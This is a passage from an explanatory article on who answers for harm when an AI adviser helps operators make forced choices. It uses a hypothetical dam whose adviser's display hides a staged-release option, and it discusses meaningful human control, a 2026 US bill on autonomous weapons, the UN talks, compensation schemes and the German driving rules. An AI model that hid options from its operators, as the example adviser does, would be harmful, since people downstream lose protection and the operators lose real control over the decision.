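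Several of the listed risks apply to the dam. Operators might trust the adviser so much that they stop phoning the upstream reservoir. They might forget how to plan a release by hand. The owner might also have no way to check the adviser's list without using the adviser. To get a good score, the owner would have to fix these problems before the flood, which would also help the residents.

But the scorecard is designed to protect workers, not the residents along the channel. A system could leave the operator calm, well trained and in control and still flood homes that another system would have kept dry. The owner would need a similar list of risks to the people downstream. Neither the scorecard nor the interviews would compensate anyone after a flood.

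### Meaningful human control

Campaigners and diplomats began using the phrase "meaningful human control" in debates about autonomous weapons, often without defining it. Devitt reports Miller's legal definition of it as the control that commanders need to prevent and suppress violations of the laws of war. Commanders must understand a weapon's purpose, capabilities and limits, and restrict where and for how long it operates. They may have to supervise it more closely where there are many civilians.

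The philosophers Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven proposed a more general account in 2018, with the two conditions that the experiment on the hospital's AI system varied. *Tracking* requires the system to respond to people's moral reasons and to the relevant facts. *Tracing* requires someone involved to understand the system and to know that others may rightly hold them responsible for its effects.

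Both conditions can hold when every option causes harm. Suppose no staged release was possible. The adviser took account of the danger to the town and the channel and showed both to the operator, who understood the forecast and knew they would have to answer for the result. The operator had meaningful control over which harm to risk, but could not avoid putting someone at risk. Miller's definition also allows this, because a commander can fully control a lawful attack that kills civilians.

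Hiding the staged release breaks the tracking condition, because the display reflected complaints about clutter but not a strong reason to keep the homes dry. It may also break the tracing condition. The designer understood the cut-off but perhaps not what it could do in a flood, and the operator, who understood the flood, had never heard of the cut-off. If no one person understood both, their combined knowledge does not amount to control. The owner could fix this by training the operator or by making one engineer responsible for the whole system.

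Meaningful control is a good standard for the system but a poor guide to blame. An inquiry might treat a finding that the operator had full control as a finding of fault, though it would show only that the operator can give an explanation. The standard also leaves out people outside the system who removed the good options, such as the managers who kept the upstream reservoir full, and it provides no money for the households.

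### The US bill and the UN talks

Some American lawmakers want to put human responsibility for AI weapons into law. Don Beyer and three colleagues introduced the *Human Authority Over Autonomous Weapons Act of 2026* in the U.S. House of Representatives on July 16, 2026. The bill, H.R. 9729, went to the House Armed Services Committee. It would make any use of force with an autonomous or AI-enabled system subject to "human command responsibility", and would require the Pentagon to set up procedures that:

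- identify each commander or operator responsible for authorising, supervising and ending the use of force
- ensure "human oversight, approval, or a human-in-the-loop" for any intentionally lethal use
- for the first five years, make a commander or operator verify each target with a source or data "not exclusively generated by artificial intelligence"

Missile defence would be exempt. The Pentagon would have to report within a year on its procedures and on how much they had prevented or delayed the use of force.

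The Pentagon already has a policy on appropriate levels of human judgment, as Axios' *Bipartisan lawmakers push human oversight of AI weapons* (2026) points out, and the bill would add to it. The sponsors promise "meaningful human oversight" in a press release from the Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, *Beyer, Barrett, Jacobs Introduce Bipartisan Legislation Requiring Human Control Over Autonomous Weapons* (2026), but the word "meaningful" does not appear in the bill. The second procedure joins its safeguards with "or", so oversight alone might be enough, even if the overseer understood little about the system.

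Small Wars Journal's *Human Judgment at Machine Speed* (2026) objects that the answer "cannot be reduced to who clicks last". This is a fair objection to the first procedure, which names commanders and operators but no designers or buyers, so a victim's family would learn whom to ask about the attack but not whom to ask about the software.

The second-source rule is the most useful part of the bill, because it would give the human independent information. It would catch a system that had mistaken refugees for soldiers, but would be much less likely to reveal that the system had left out an option. A dam operator under a similar rule might check the adviser's forecast against a gauge, find it accurate, and open the gate without learning that a staged release was possible. For forced choices, the rule should also require someone to look for alternatives without using the AI.

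Congress may act through its annual defence bill instead. The Senate's draft would have commanders exercise "ultimate human responsibility" over lethal force, according to Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Fears Lead to Proposed Ban on AI Killer Robots, Spying* (2026). The Senate Armed Services Committee (2026) released a negotiated text of the bill on December 8, and any such rule will bind the Pentagon only if the version Congress passes includes it. H.R. 9729 will lapse in early January 2027 if it has not passed by then.

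International rules are further away. In November 2026 the 128 states in the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons met in Geneva but could not agree on a mandate to negotiate a binding ban on fully autonomous weapons (Ziegler, *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus*, 2026). JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) attributes the failure to American and Russian opposition. Russia would not accept even the word "negotiate", so the states agreed to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument" (Løvold, *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, 2026). Experts will keep drafting it until 2028 and will recommend whether it should be binding, according to the Japanese news site 日本時事新聞's *自律型兵器、法的拘束力ある規制の交渉入りに合意できず* (2026). Even a binding ban on weapons that choose their own targets would not cover most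 human-machine teams, in which a person makes the final choice.

### Payment without blame

Proving fault can take years, and the households need somewhere to live. Strict liability, which List suggested for some AI systems, would avoid the delay because it does not depend on fault. In the leading English case, *Rylands v Fletcher* (1868), water from a mill owner's new reservoir broke through old shafts and flooded a neighbour's coal mine. The House of Lords made the mill owner pay although he had not been careless.

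The six households might still not be compensated under that rule. English courts soon made an exception for extraordinary natural events, and in 1985 a judge held that the rule does not cover deliberate releases. In that case, police had fired a gas canister into a gunsmith's shop to drive out an armed man, and the shop burned down. Necessity excused firing the canister, but the police had to pay because they had negligently fired it with no firefighting equipment at hand. To compensate the households without proof of fault, a new law would have to make the dam's owner liable for deliberate releases as well.

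The new law should also cover the harm from keeping the gate closed. If each death cost the owner £2 million, the expected bill would be £72 million for keeping the gate closed and £2 million for opening it, including £1.8 million for the homes. An owner who had to pay in both cases would want the gate open, but one who automatically paid for opening it and could blame a dam failure on the storm might tell operators to wait.

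War torts would extend the idea to armed conflict. Rebecca Crootof, the legal scholar who reviewed Danaher's argument, proposed in 2016 that states should pay for serious violations of the laws of war by autonomous weapons, even if no person had intended them. A lawful choice of the lesser evil would not count as a violation, so its victims would get nothing under that proposal. In 2022 Crootof proposed a broader scheme that would make states pay for civilian harm from lawful acts too, which would cover these forced choices. War torts would make compensation an obligation, unlike the condolence payments the United States made after the Kunduz attack. States would have to agree to the scheme, however, and the Geneva talks show how hard it is to get agreement on much weaker rules.

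An insurance fund spreads the cost further. The US vaccine injury programme collects 75 cents per dose for each disease that a vaccine prevents, and compensates the few people whom vaccines injure, regardless of fault. The dam case is similar because a small group suffers for the benefit of a larger one. If there is a 2% chance each year of a flood that destroys £1.8 million of homes, the fund would need about £36,000 a year from this dam's owner. It could pay the households within weeks, even if the owner had gone bankrupt.

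A flat levy would give the owner no reason to repair the spillway. But if the fund dropped the levy once the homes were safe, a £400,000 repair would save the owner £36,000 a year and cost about £16,000 a year in interest. Strict liability creates the same incentive without a levy.

The legal scholar Robert Cooter, whom Walker-Munro and Assaad quote, distinguishes the sanctions that criminal law imposes from the prices that civil law puts on activities. Payment without fault is a price, which suits cases where the operator did nothing wrong, because the households can receive their money without accusing anyone. But a quick payment can end an inquiry before anyone finds the cut-off, so the law should make the owner disclose the adviser's log as well as pay.

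### Rules fixed in advance

In 2017 a German government commission on automated driving published 20 ethical rules, some of which try to settle forced choices in advance. A car must damage property or hurt animals if this prevents injury to people. In an unavoidable crash, its software may not choose between people by age, sex, or physical or mental condition, and may not offset victims against one another. The commission allowed that programming cars to reduce the number of injuries might be justifiable, but added that those who create the risks of traffic must not sacrifice people who have no part in them. It also thought that programmers could not standardise a choice between one life and another in an ethically unquestionable way.

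A 2021 law on driverless vehicles keeps the less controversial parts. The vehicle's system must aim to avoid and reduce harm. If some harm is unavoidable, the system must give human life the highest priority. If it cannot avoid endangering one person or another, it may not choose between them based on personal characteristics.

At the dam, the priority of life over property allows the operator to flood the six homes to save the town. The resident is a harder case. The aim of reducing deaths favours opening the gate, but someone could argue that the operator would be sacrificing people in the channel who had no part in the danger to the town. The 2021 law avoids this conflict by not mentioning numbers, perhaps because of the German Constitutional Court's 2006 decision on hijacked aircraft. A dam owner would need a more definite rule, such as the threshold of 20 times as many expected deaths.

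Still, fixing rules in advance lets residents object to them before a flood and gives designers a standard to work to. A display that hid the staged release would breach the requirement to avoid and reduce harm, because that option would have kept the homes dry.

Germany also combines its rules with compensation. The vehicle's keeper is generally liable for injuries and damage, even without proof of fault, and must carry insurance. A human "technical supervisor" can switch the vehicle off remotely and approve manoeuvres the vehicle proposes when it cannot continue by itself. A similar law for dams would give the operator a rule to follow and let households claim from an insurer, but someone would still have to make sure the software proposed every option worth considering.

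### What each framework gives

| Framework | The harmed person | The operator | The designer |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Chain of responsibility | An investigation of everyone involved, but no automatic payment | Protection, if no further check was reasonably practicable | A duty to test the display and disclose what it hides |
| York mapping method | A list of whom to ask, and about what | A clear line between causing harm and deserving blame | Questions about what they could have foreseen |
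| Devitt's interviews and scorecard | Perhaps a safer system, but no payment | Early warning of pressure or lost skills | Evidence of how people use the display |
| Meaningful human control | At least one person who can explain what happened | Enough understanding to answer for the choice | A duty to make the system respond to residents' interests |
| US bill (military only) | A named commander or operator | A duty to verify targets | No new duty |
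| Strict liability | Money from the owner without proof of fault | Less pressure to deny or admit fault | A possible claim from the owner |
| War torts | Money from the state, and in the 2022 version for lawful harm too | No new personal liability | No direct duty |
| Insurance fund | Quick payment, even if the owner is bankrupt | Less pressure to deny or admit fault | Pressure to improve, if the levy depends on the risk |
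| German-style rules | Priorities known in advance, and an insurer who pays | A rule to follow | A standard to design to |
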